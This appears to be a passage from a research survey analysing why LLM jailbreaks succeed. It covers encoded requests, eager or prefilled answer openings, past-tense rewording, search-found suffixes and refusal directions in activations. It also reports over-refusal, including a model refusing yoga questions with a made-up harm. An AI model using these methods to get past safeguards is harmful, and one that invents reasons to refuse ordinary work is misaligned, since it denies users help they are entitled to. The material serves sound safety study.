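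The evidence from the eager opening on GPT-4 is weaker. If the two requests that succeeded with the greeting were among the seven that succeeded with the eager phrase, five outcomes changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16. If they were different requests, the changes split seven to two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence from GPT-3.5 is firmer, because its 9 successes against 1 would happen by chance at most about 2% of the time.

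The content of the added instruction therefore probably matters, not just its presence, though each ablation tried only one wording. The results also can't show which stage of training creates the pressure. Testing that directly would require training otherwise identical models with different amounts of instruction-following training, which outsiders could not do with GPT-4 or Claude. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation was only indirect and call for replications on open models.

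In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) test more precisely how much the start of the answer matters. They inserted text imitating the beginning of a cooperative line of reasoning on 32 open-weight models. Placing this text at the end of the user's message raised the attack success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points, while writing the same kind of text directly into the start of the model's answer raised it by 35 to 41 points.

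The continuation step of competing objectives predicts this. Li and colleagues give another reason: safety training rarely includes answers that have already begun badly, so the model hasn't learned to recover from them. This is a form of mismatched generalization in which the unfamiliar text is in the answer instead of the prompt.

### Encoded requests and the limits of the weaker model

Encoding requests in Base64 worked as a jailbreak for 11 of the 32 requests on GPT-4 but for only one on GPT-3.5, which gave 29 unclear answers. GPT-3.5 also failed to answer a harmless encoded question about a unicorn, so it resisted the attack mainly because it could not read Base64. Wei and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

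In their ablations, safety training apparently carried over to most encoded requests, as long as GPT-4 replied in plain English. The full attack encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer. When they encoded only the request, GPT-4 refused 28 times and gave a harmful answer 3 times. In one example, it wrote out the decoded request, which was about money laundering, and then refused it. When they left the request in plain English and asked for an encoded answer, it gave a harmful answer twice.

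Wei and colleagues suggest that the partly written answer influences whether the model refuses, as it does when the answer opens eagerly. Another possibility is that GPT-4 had learned to refuse in ordinary language but not in Base64. Either way, the standard example of mismatched generalization depends heavily on how the answer begins, and hiding the request explains only part of its success.

Encoding remained a problem for some later models. Li and colleagues found that Base64 methods raised the success rate more than fourfold on the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. But one of the three methods they name encodes only the answer, and the other two also include the eager opening and the ban on refusal phrases. The combinations therefore still work, but the result doesn't show how much the encoded request adds.

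### What happens when developers train against one family

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They report that every role-play attack on it failed, although their full results list three successes out of 32 for one prompt that mixes role-play with a dictated rant. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Yet for each of the 32 requests, some other attack succeeded on Claude.

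Claude also refused the harmless unicorn question when it was placed in AIM or another of the role-play prompts. This suggests that Claude had partly learned to refuse a style of prompt, regardless of what the prompt asked for. Mismatched generalization predicts this, because safety training protects against inputs that resemble the training examples but not against inputs that differ too much from them.

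*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) discusses a comparison in which GPT-4 resisted 78 public jailbreaks much better than GPT-3.5 did. It notes that GPT-4's safety training may simply have included those prompts.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported a similar limit for unfinished prompts, which leave a harmful text for the model to complete. After a Qwen3 model was tuned to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt, most of the other kinds became more effective as attacks. The tuning also helped more with complete prompts than with unfinished ones, even though all the tuning examples were unfinished. The proposed reason is that breaking off mid-text to refuse conflicts with the model's training to keep a text coherent. The experiment thus shows signs of both mismatched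 generalization and competing objectives, so the attack is hard to classify under just one.

### The argument that scale alone will not help

Wei and colleagues argue that neither problem goes away when developers make models larger. For competing objectives, they point to the formula used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. Simplified, training maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

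The reward is high for answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The other terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model close to its earlier behaviour and good at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore trades off against the other goals even during safety training, including in larger models, which train on the same formula.

The formula shows that there is a trade-off, but not that jailbreaks must succeed because of it. A larger model might do better on all three terms, for instance by learning to move naturally from an eager opening to a refusal. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use, so refusing them need not reduce overall fluency much.

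The argument from mismatched generalization is that each new ability gives attackers another kind of input that safety training may not cover. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might. The general expectation that such abilities would grow has held up. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. However, they tested ability with science questions, so their results can't show whether safety training had kept pace.

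Direct comparisons of robustness point in different directions:

- Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models imitate human attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted.
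- Li and colleagues found no general link between size and safety across their 32 models. In most families the larger models were more vulnerable, while in the Gemma family they were safer.
- *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust on classification tasks. When researchers trained them on attacks, however, larger models needed fewer examples to improve.

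These findings conflict less than they appear to. Panfilov and colleagues compared models from different developers and years, and newer models tend to have had more safety training as well as more ability. They also left out encodings, the type of attack in which a model's ability should help the attacker most. Within one model family, where safety training is probably more alike, size brought no reliable benefit. The results support the claim that scale alone won't solve the problem, but they give no reason to think that scale is useless when developers also supply the right training examples.

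Wei and colleagues therefore recommend "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass an encoded request, and human reviewers may struggle with disguised text too. Attackers can also use a model's own abilities against it. In one of the paper's attacks, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request so that the prompt could split them up. This attack worked on Claude for 19 of 32 requests.

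Parity is a sensible minimum for filters, but it addresses mismatched generalization much better than competing objectives. Even if a safety mechanism interprets a request perfectly, the model's other training could still override it. Wei and colleagues recognise this and suggest that solving competing objectives may require building human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. They give no way to measure parity, so a developer can't tell from their account when a model has reached it.

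### What would count against the hypothesis

The two causes can explain nearly any jailbreak. If a prompt looks unlike typical safety data, mismatched generalization can explain its success, and if it looks familiar, competing objectives still can, because the prompt contains some instruction that could compete with safety. Researchers usually assign the label after seeing the attack work, and many of the strongest attacks are given both labels.

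Mismatched generalization is a circular explanation if the only evidence that safety training missed an input is that the attack succeeded. To avoid this, researchers need to choose a measure of coverage in advance, such as the number of similar examples in the safety data. If the explanation is right, attacks should succeed less often as coverage rises. If a model had been trained on thousands of varied refusals of harmful Base64 requests and still answered such requests as readily as before, lack of coverage could not be the reason. Researchers can run this test on some models because their training data is published, but not on the ones that Wei and colleagues studied.

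Researchers could test the competing-objectives explanation by giving several copies of a model the same safety training but different amounts of instruction training. If the explanation is right, copies that follow instructions more faithfully should be jailbroken more often by prompts that tell the model to begin its answer eagerly. Equal success rates across the copies would cast doubt on the claimed role of instruction-following. Researchers can also compare how attacks attributed to competing objectives and attacks attributed to mismatched generalization change a model's activations.

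An experiment by Chang and colleagues on 150 small models bears on both causes. If the causes lie in the data and the training method, models with the same data and method should fail on the same prompts. The researchers measured how often each model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for random variation in the answers. The correlation was 0.984 between two safety-trained copies of one pretrained model. It fell to 0.811 when the models were pretrained on the same data but with different initial random numbers and a different data order. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

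So chance events in pretraining affect which prompts break a model, and in this experiment they mattered more than the choice of data. A correlation of about 0.8 is still high, so causes that all the models share could also matter a lot. The choice of data also accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they broke overall. The two failure modes may still explain why a family of attacks works on many models, but they can't explain which prompts will break a particular one. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, so the relative effects of chance and data could be different in larger ones.

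### How the labels have shifted

Later researchers have loosened the definitions. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses the two failure modes as categories in a safety test, and defines competing objectives as a general competition between a model's capabilities and its safety objectives. Wei and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for prompts that force a model to choose between complying and giving an answer that the rest of its training penalises. Under the looser definition, almost any attack on a capable model could count as a case of competing objectives.

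*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) ties these categories to regions of the training data to make them more precise. The largest region is all the pretraining data. Within the preference training data, responses can be helpful, harmful, or both. Competing objectives occur where responses are both, because training must trade helpfulness off against harmlessness. Mismatched generalization occurs in the parts of the pretraining data that preference training doesn't cover.

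Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that safety training doesn't cover well enough. For these requests, a small change to the prompt, such as a typo or a suffix found by a search program, can get the model to answer. Their fourth category is mixed attacks, which combine at least two of the weaknesses. They put the work of Wei and colleagues in this category.

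The extra category fills a gap, because a request with one odd suffix is still mostly ordinary English, and it is hard to say that safety training never covered it. But thin coverage differs from no coverage only in degree, and Peláez-González and colleagues do not measure where any attack falls. They use their regions to organise the literature, and the boundaries between them depend on judgement.

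Classifying jailbreaks by cause takes considerable judgement. Wei and colleagues classify prompts that ask the model to begin its answer eagerly as competing objectives. When the attacker writes that opening into the answer directly, Peláez-González and colleagues classify the attack as mismatched generalization, arguing that it manipulates the model's output in a way safety training didn't cover. Yet in both cases the model continues an answer that has already agreed to help. Suffixes found by search are just as hard to classify. Peláez-González and colleagues count them as failures of robustness, while Shayegani and colleagues group them with competing objectives because the search looks for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely.

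### Combined attacks on a newer model

Combining jailbreak techniques worked very well in 2023. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when they appear together. They ran the test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. It had also trained the model to reason about safety before answering and to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

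The attack combined an educational framing, an expert role, and a side task in which the model rated its own answer. The researchers prepared ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm and reported in how many categories each version of the attack succeeded.

| Elements used | Categories broken |
|---|---|
| Framing | 1 of 7 |
| Framing and role | 2 of 7 |
| Role and side task | 3 of 7 |
| Framing and side task | 5 of 7 |
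| All three | 5 of 7 |

Shida and colleagues interpret the rise from 14% to 71% as support for mismatched generalization. They think the model had learned to handle each technique alone but not the combinations, which are too numerous to cover in training. They also suggest that several demands at once overload the model's reasoning about safety.

The results support a much weaker conclusion. The researchers report results for only the framing on its own, so they have not shown that the model resists the role or the side task separately. Combining all three elements worked no better than combining two, and every version with the side task worked better than every version without it. The side task alone might therefore account for most of the effect. With seven categories, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

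The results don't establish mismatched generalization as the cause either. Shida and colleagues give requests "for educational purposes" as an example of competing objectives, and their own attack uses an educational framing. As for overload, they did not measure how much of the model's reasoning went to safety under each version. If overload were the cause, an unrelated side task of equal difficulty should weaken refusals about as much as the self-rating did, and a harder one should weaken them further.

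## Refusals that depend on wording and on the first words of the answer

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are such broad explanations that nearly any jailbreak fits one or the other. Two narrower explanations specify more exactly what a model learns from safety training. One is that the model learns to refuse requests with certain wordings. The other is that training mainly changes the first few tokens of its answers, so safety depends on how an answer begins.

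### Asking about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests for instructions as questions about how people used to do the same thing. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and the attack on a request counted as a success if any rewording drew a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B.

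Any attack looks stronger with twenty tries, but a single rewording already worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The success rate also depended on the judge. GPT-4 was the judge for these figures. A second judge, whose instructions required specific details, gave success rates of 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the tense. Future-tense questions raised GPT-4o's rate to 61%, so much of the effect on that model may come from turning an order into a question. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they reached only 5%, so the past tense mattered a great deal there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the attack to models that handle images as well as text, found it much less effective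 when the rewording didn't fit naturally into a discussion of history, which suggests that the historical setting matters more than the verb tense.

The attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is because such requests contain telltale words in any tense. We would expect this pattern if models refuse partly by recognising words.

They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on past-tense versions of 50 other requests. They measured over-refusal with harmless requests on similar topics.

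| Share of refusals in the added training data | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model could evidently learn to refuse these questions but had lacked examples of them in training. However, it also began refusing harmless requests, and the test covered only the type of attack it had just trained on. Training against a different type gave no such protection. Past-tense questions succeeded on 98% of requests against R2D2, a model trained to resist suffixes found by search.

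Later tests found the same weakness in other models. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) reports success rates of 28% to 51% on four small open models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes tests by OpenAI in which Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were particularly vulnerable to past-tense questions. All of these models are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

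Park and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the four models and identified a few attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) that seemed to be involved in the attack. Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the failure but explain at most about a third of it in any model.

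### Cues that trigger refusal

If models refuse partly because of wording, we should expect them to answer harmful requests that lack the familiar cues and refuse harmless requests that contain them.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for refusals that depend on wording. They found that popular test sets are full of openly sinister phrases that a real attacker would avoid. In one set, AdvBench, more than 45% of the requests are nearly identical to another request. When they rewrote the AdvBench requests without the sinister phrases, the average attack success rate on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 3.9% to 87.5%.

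This effect is very large, but the rewriting did more than remove words. It also moved real people and institutions into fictional settings, which is itself a jailbreak technique. GPT-5.1 also both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. The result shows that models that look safe on a standard test can fail badly on reworded versions of it, but it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the missing phrases.

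Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, added a cue instead of removing one. They took a sentence common in a part of OLMo-2-7B's training data that contains no refusals, and placed it before 1,000 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. They attribute this to the sentence's grammatical pattern, which the model had learned to associate with a subject area. But when they kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, the refusal rate was 36%, so the exact words seem to matter much more than the grammar. The added sentence is also an instruction to do something else, which the model may sometimes have followed instead of giving a harmful answer.

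Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied the opposite mistake. One of their examples is a request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal without marking which part is objectionable, so the model may learn to associate refusal with filing cabinets, or with requests to explain the steps of something. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

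To test the idea, they removed the harmful content from the training requests and kept the rest. The filing-cabinet request, for example, became a question about retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests, it refused 71%. The rate was 45% for looser rewordings that dropped some original details.

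Shared cues can't explain all the over-refusal, though. With general-purpose harmless examples in the mixture, the model also refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about crime. The model may have learned to refuse anything that didn't resemble the harmless examples.

When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 of those general examples with 248 built from the refusal triggers, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, and refusals on a set of ordinary chatbot questions fell from 57% to 21%. The model also answered harmful requests more often, with the rate rising from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark. The scoring relied on stock refusal phrases, so it could miss refusals worded differently. Still, the 248 examples apparently helped the model distinguish the harmful part of a request from the rest.

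### The first few tokens of the answer

The second explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and call it shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" shows that starting an answer with a refusal is nearly enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with the thing refused, so the base model was already likely to continue refusing. Safety training could achieve nearly the same result by making such openings more likely and changing little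 else.

To find out whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained model with its base model at each position in a harmful answer. They gave both models the same request and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, then measured how far apart their predictions for token *k* were. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*ₖ = Σ *p*_trained(*v*) × ln[*p*_trained(*v*) / *p*_base(*v*)]

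The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions become more different.

Suppose, in an invented example, that at each position a model can only turn to a refusal or continue with the harmful answer.

| Position in the answer | Chance that the base model refuses | Chance that the trained model refuses | KL divergence |
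|---|---|---|---|
| 1st token | 20% | 98% | 1.48 |
| 2nd token | 5% | 30% | 0.32 |
| 10th token | 1% | 2% | 0.004 |

On a plain request, this trained model begins a harmful answer only 2% of the time, so it looks safe. But if an attacker gets nine harmful tokens into the answer, the model is hardly more likely to stop than one with no safety training. Qi and colleagues found this general pattern in real Llama and Gemma models, which diverged from their base versions much more at the first few tokens than later on.

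The divergence reflects every difference between the models, including ones unrelated to safety, such as the particular way a chat model has learned to start its answers. In *ShallowDefend*, even the unaligned comparison model differed sharply from the base model at the first token. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that the tokens a base model still prefers more strongly than its trained version does are mostly punctuation and formatting.

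Experiments that change the opening are therefore better evidence. When Qi and colleagues wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the trained Llama model, it gave a harmful answer 42% of the time. With 40 tokens the rate was 57%, so the model still often avoided giving one. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples, which can undo safety training, changed the first few tokens most. When they limited how much this fine-tuning could change the model's output, mainly at the first five tokens, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%.

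### Why training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write sample answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the model learns little from the later words of a refusal. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. At the start of a refusal *p* might be 0.05, so the increase is large. After several words of apology, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so the increase is smaller. Their proof assumes that *p* gets close to 1, but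 in their measurements on two Llama models it levelled off at around 0.5, which would weaken the training signal at later tokens without eliminating it.

The divergence doesn't have to be concentrated at the start. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found high divergence throughout the response, while *ShallowDefend* reports divergence spread over an assessment the model writes before deciding whether to answer.

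### Which attacks this explains

Shallow alignment best explains attacks that change how the answer begins. The attacker may write the opening of the answer, tell the model to begin with an eager phrase, or forbid the usual refusal phrases. Sampling many answers can also work, because one may happen to start without a refusal.

Suffixes found by search fit this pattern too, since most are optimized to make the model open its answer agreeably. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested this with activation patching, copying activations from just before the answer in successful attacks into failed attacks with the same requests. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so the outcome of these attacks depends heavily on what the model computes just before it starts to write.

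Shallow alignment is a much less useful explanation for jailbreaks that use past-tense questions, translations or encoded requests. These change only the request, and the model then produces a helpful opening on its own. Shallow alignment may explain why the model doesn't stop partway through its answer, but not why it failed to refuse at the start.

Failures can also begin later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of harmful text into the middle of a refusal and found that models could continue from it, even after a long and proper refusal. Protecting a longer opening would therefore not be enough, because a model needs to be able to return to refusing at any point.

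### Special cases or rivals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify the past-tense attack as mismatched generalization, because adding the missing examples to the training data closed the gap. Dependence on wording is a special case of that failure. If models have learned the wrong cues, they should both miss harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, such as questions about filing cabinets. Gaps in the coverage of safety training would explain only the missed harmful requests.

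Shallow alignment combines parts of both failure modes, since the model tends to continue an agreeable opening and lacks training on answers that begin badly. Researchers can measure the divergence before running any attack, which makes it harder to use shallow alignment to explain every success after the fact.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns which requests a model refuses and the other how long it keeps refusing once an answer has begun. If a model can have either fault without the other, training it to recover from harmful openings should do little against past-tense questions, and training it on past-tense examples should do little against openings that the attacker writes. Qi and colleagues tested their deeper training against attacks on the opening of the answer, including suffixes and repeated sampling, so their results don't establish whether it helps against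 past-tense questions.

After Park and colleagues repaired the past-tense weakness in a Llama model, the success rate of suffix attacks also fell, from 15% to 1%. But the model's refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 29% to 67%. The two weaknesses may share a cause, though a model that refuses more requests in general would resist more suffix attacks even if they don't.

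### Did the model learn the intended aim?

The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues from the success of simple rewordings that models never learned the goal of not helping people do serious harm. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned a different goal from the one its developers were training for, and the difference shows only when conditions change.

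The argument covers only requests that are plainly harmful. Developers didn't reward answers to these, so the training signal was correct. The rule against answering them is simple, the web is full of examples of it, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it. Models also appear to detect that the requests are harmful, even while answering them. Yet changing a request's tense, language or file format is often enough to get an answer, and such a change wouldn't fool a person who understood the rule. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule that happened to produce refusals during training. It takes this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will naturally adopt common human values because their training data is full of them.

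One commenter replies that someone can be tricked into doing harm without having bad values. A defender of the argument answers that this excuse applies only to someone who believes something false, while a jailbroken model often seems to know what it is doing. Another commenter points out that many jailbreaks do tell the model a false story, in which helping would be right. If such stories work because they offer moral reasons, the model must give those reasons some weight, and its fault is gullibility.

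Another reply is that a language model can play many characters, and a role-play prompt replaces the well-behaved assistant with a different one. The essay's author accepts that this may be a better description but responds that safety depends on the whole system. If a stranger can easily get the model to play a harmful character, training has failed to make the good one dominant.

A model might also have the right aim but fail to act on it. In tests by OpenAI (2025), Claude Opus 4 was told to keep a password secret. In its reasoning, the model identified a user's message as a trick and decided not to reveal the password, but its answer repeated the message along with the password. This shows that a correct judgement in the reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. However, it is a single example involving a secret rather than serious harm, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable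 guide to what drives a model's behaviour.

The past-tense results for OpenAI's o1 models are harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the summaries of the models' reasoning often mentioned possible harm, then gave the historical setting as a reason to answer. This could reflect a real concern about harm with a badly judged exception for history, or equally a learned habit of answering historical questions. The answers were often less specific than those of other models, which fits the first reading slightly better. People also have legitimate reasons to ask about the history of weapons or fraud.

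Refusal triggers are better evidence for the essay's view, because a model that refused only to prevent harm would have no reason to refuse a question about retrieving documents legally. But Xue and colleagues produced this behaviour by fine-tuning small models on a narrow set of refusals, so it may be less common in models with broader training. Even where it occurs, it shows only that some refusals depend on the wrong cues. The same model could still have learned something about harm, and to find out, researchers would have to measure whether it detects the harm in requests it still answers.

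## How refusal is represented inside a model

Jailbreaks as different as role-play, past-tense questions and suffixes found by search could all have the same effect inside a model. If refusal always depends on one quantity in the activations, every successful attack must lower that quantity. In 2024, researchers found a candidate, the refusal direction. Later experiments also found that it strongly affects refusal, but they gave conflicting evidence about whether it is the only such direction.

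### Subtracting one average from another

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with openly available weights, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the markers that follow the user's text, just before the answer begins. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

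*r* = (1/128) Σ *h*(harmful request) − (1/128) Σ *h*(harmless request)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token position. The result, called the difference in means, is an arrow from the average activations for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. Features such as length or topic mostly average out unless they differ systematically between the two groups. Each layer and position gives its own arrow, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

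Suppose a model has only two activations per token. Harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0) and the direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Projecting onto this direction gives the first number, which is 3 for a typical harmful request and 1 for a typical harmless one. Adding the difference to a typical harmless request moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful average. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero, so typical requests of both kinds become (0, 1) and the model can no longer distinguish them.

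### Does refusal depend on it?

Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it in order to refuse, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause refusal.

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests, and refusals dropped sharply. On Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A separate model trained to detect harmful content rated 97% of the answers safe before the change and 15% after it. The 15% is higher than the 1% because an answer can avoid refusing and still be harmless. For example, one altered model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained why it is round.

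Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. When asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. This invented claim of harm suggests that the direction does more than trigger an apology.

Removing the direction doesn't seem to have stopped refusals merely by damaging the models. Scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects close to those that models refuse. An altered model could also still write out a refusal when asked to repeat one, so the removal didn't simply block certain words.

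In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed up to ten random directions from two larger Qwen 3 models as a control, and this did not change how often they refused. But on the smallest Qwen 3 model, removing random directions raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. This control is therefore especially important for results on very small models.

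The evidence that models need the direction to refuse is weaker for Llama-2. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter version without the direction gave harmful answers 63% of the time when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). With Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rate was 4%. The same prompt barely lowered the rates for two Qwen models. At least some models can therefore refuse because of written instructions even without the direction.

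It's also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues measured it in four base models, which don't normally refuse. Harmful requests, but not harmless ones, still produced activations that lined up with the direction. So the models probably learned it from ordinary text, and safety training then connected it to refusal. The researchers acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and others have since looked for a separate harmfulness direction.

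### What a suffix does to the projection

Arditi and colleagues next used the direction to study a jailbreak. A search program produced 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat, and they picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They ran each of 128 harmful requests through the model unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

At the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests with no suffix lined up closely with the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix made little difference, but adding the suffix that jailbroke the model reduced the similarity to that direction to about the level of harmless requests.

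The drop appeared in the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction on harmful requests. With the working suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, so they apparently no longer processed the harmful content they normally detect.

This was the first direct link between a jailbreak and a model's representation of refusal. But it covers one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues did not raise the projection again to see whether the refusals came back. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* later supported the role of attention, reporting that such attacks were 2.5 to 10 times less successful when the suffix's influence on attention was limited. Researchers have to measure many attack families in the same way to learn whether role-play or encoding also lowers the projection.

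A low projection onto the refusal direction doesn't prove that a model represents a request as harmless. In the toy model, suppose an attack moves a harmful request from (3, 1) to (1.2, 4). The request is now 3.0 units from the harmless average, farther than the average harmful request, which is 2.0 units away. But its projection is 1.2, close to the harmless average of 1, so anyone who measures only the refusal direction will conclude that the attack disguised the request as harmless. Most of the movement was along the second axis, which the projection doesn't measure. That axis might track whatever made the model comply, such as the presence of a fictional character.

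*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that steering a model along a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal, although this direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The paper concludes that the persona direction doesn't work by directly cancelling the refusal direction. The two still overlap slightly, so a large step along the persona direction would somewhat lower the model's projection onto the refusal direction. If role-play prompts work this way, the change of character causes the loss of refusal. Two attacks could then produce the same low projection for different reasons.

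### From one direction to a cone

The difference in means is only one way to find a refusal direction, and it might miss others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions by their effects. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to cause refusals. The directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference in means did. The difference in means therefore probably mixes refusal with other differences between harmful and harmless requests.

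They then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, which contains all the combinations

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₖ*b*ₖ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the *k* basis directions *b* are at right angles to one another. If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone contains every arrow that points up, right or anywhere in between. Negative weights are not allowed because a reversed direction would work against refusal.

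More than one direction inside a model can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time.

The evidence weakens with each added dimension because more of the sampled directions fail to stop refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of choosing among several directions levelled off at four dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more activations per token (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

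Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. In the toy model, suppose a later layer adds half of the second number to the first, so that (3, 2) becomes (4, 2). If researchers remove the second direction before that layer, the activations stay at (3, 0), so the first number ends up at 3 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer.

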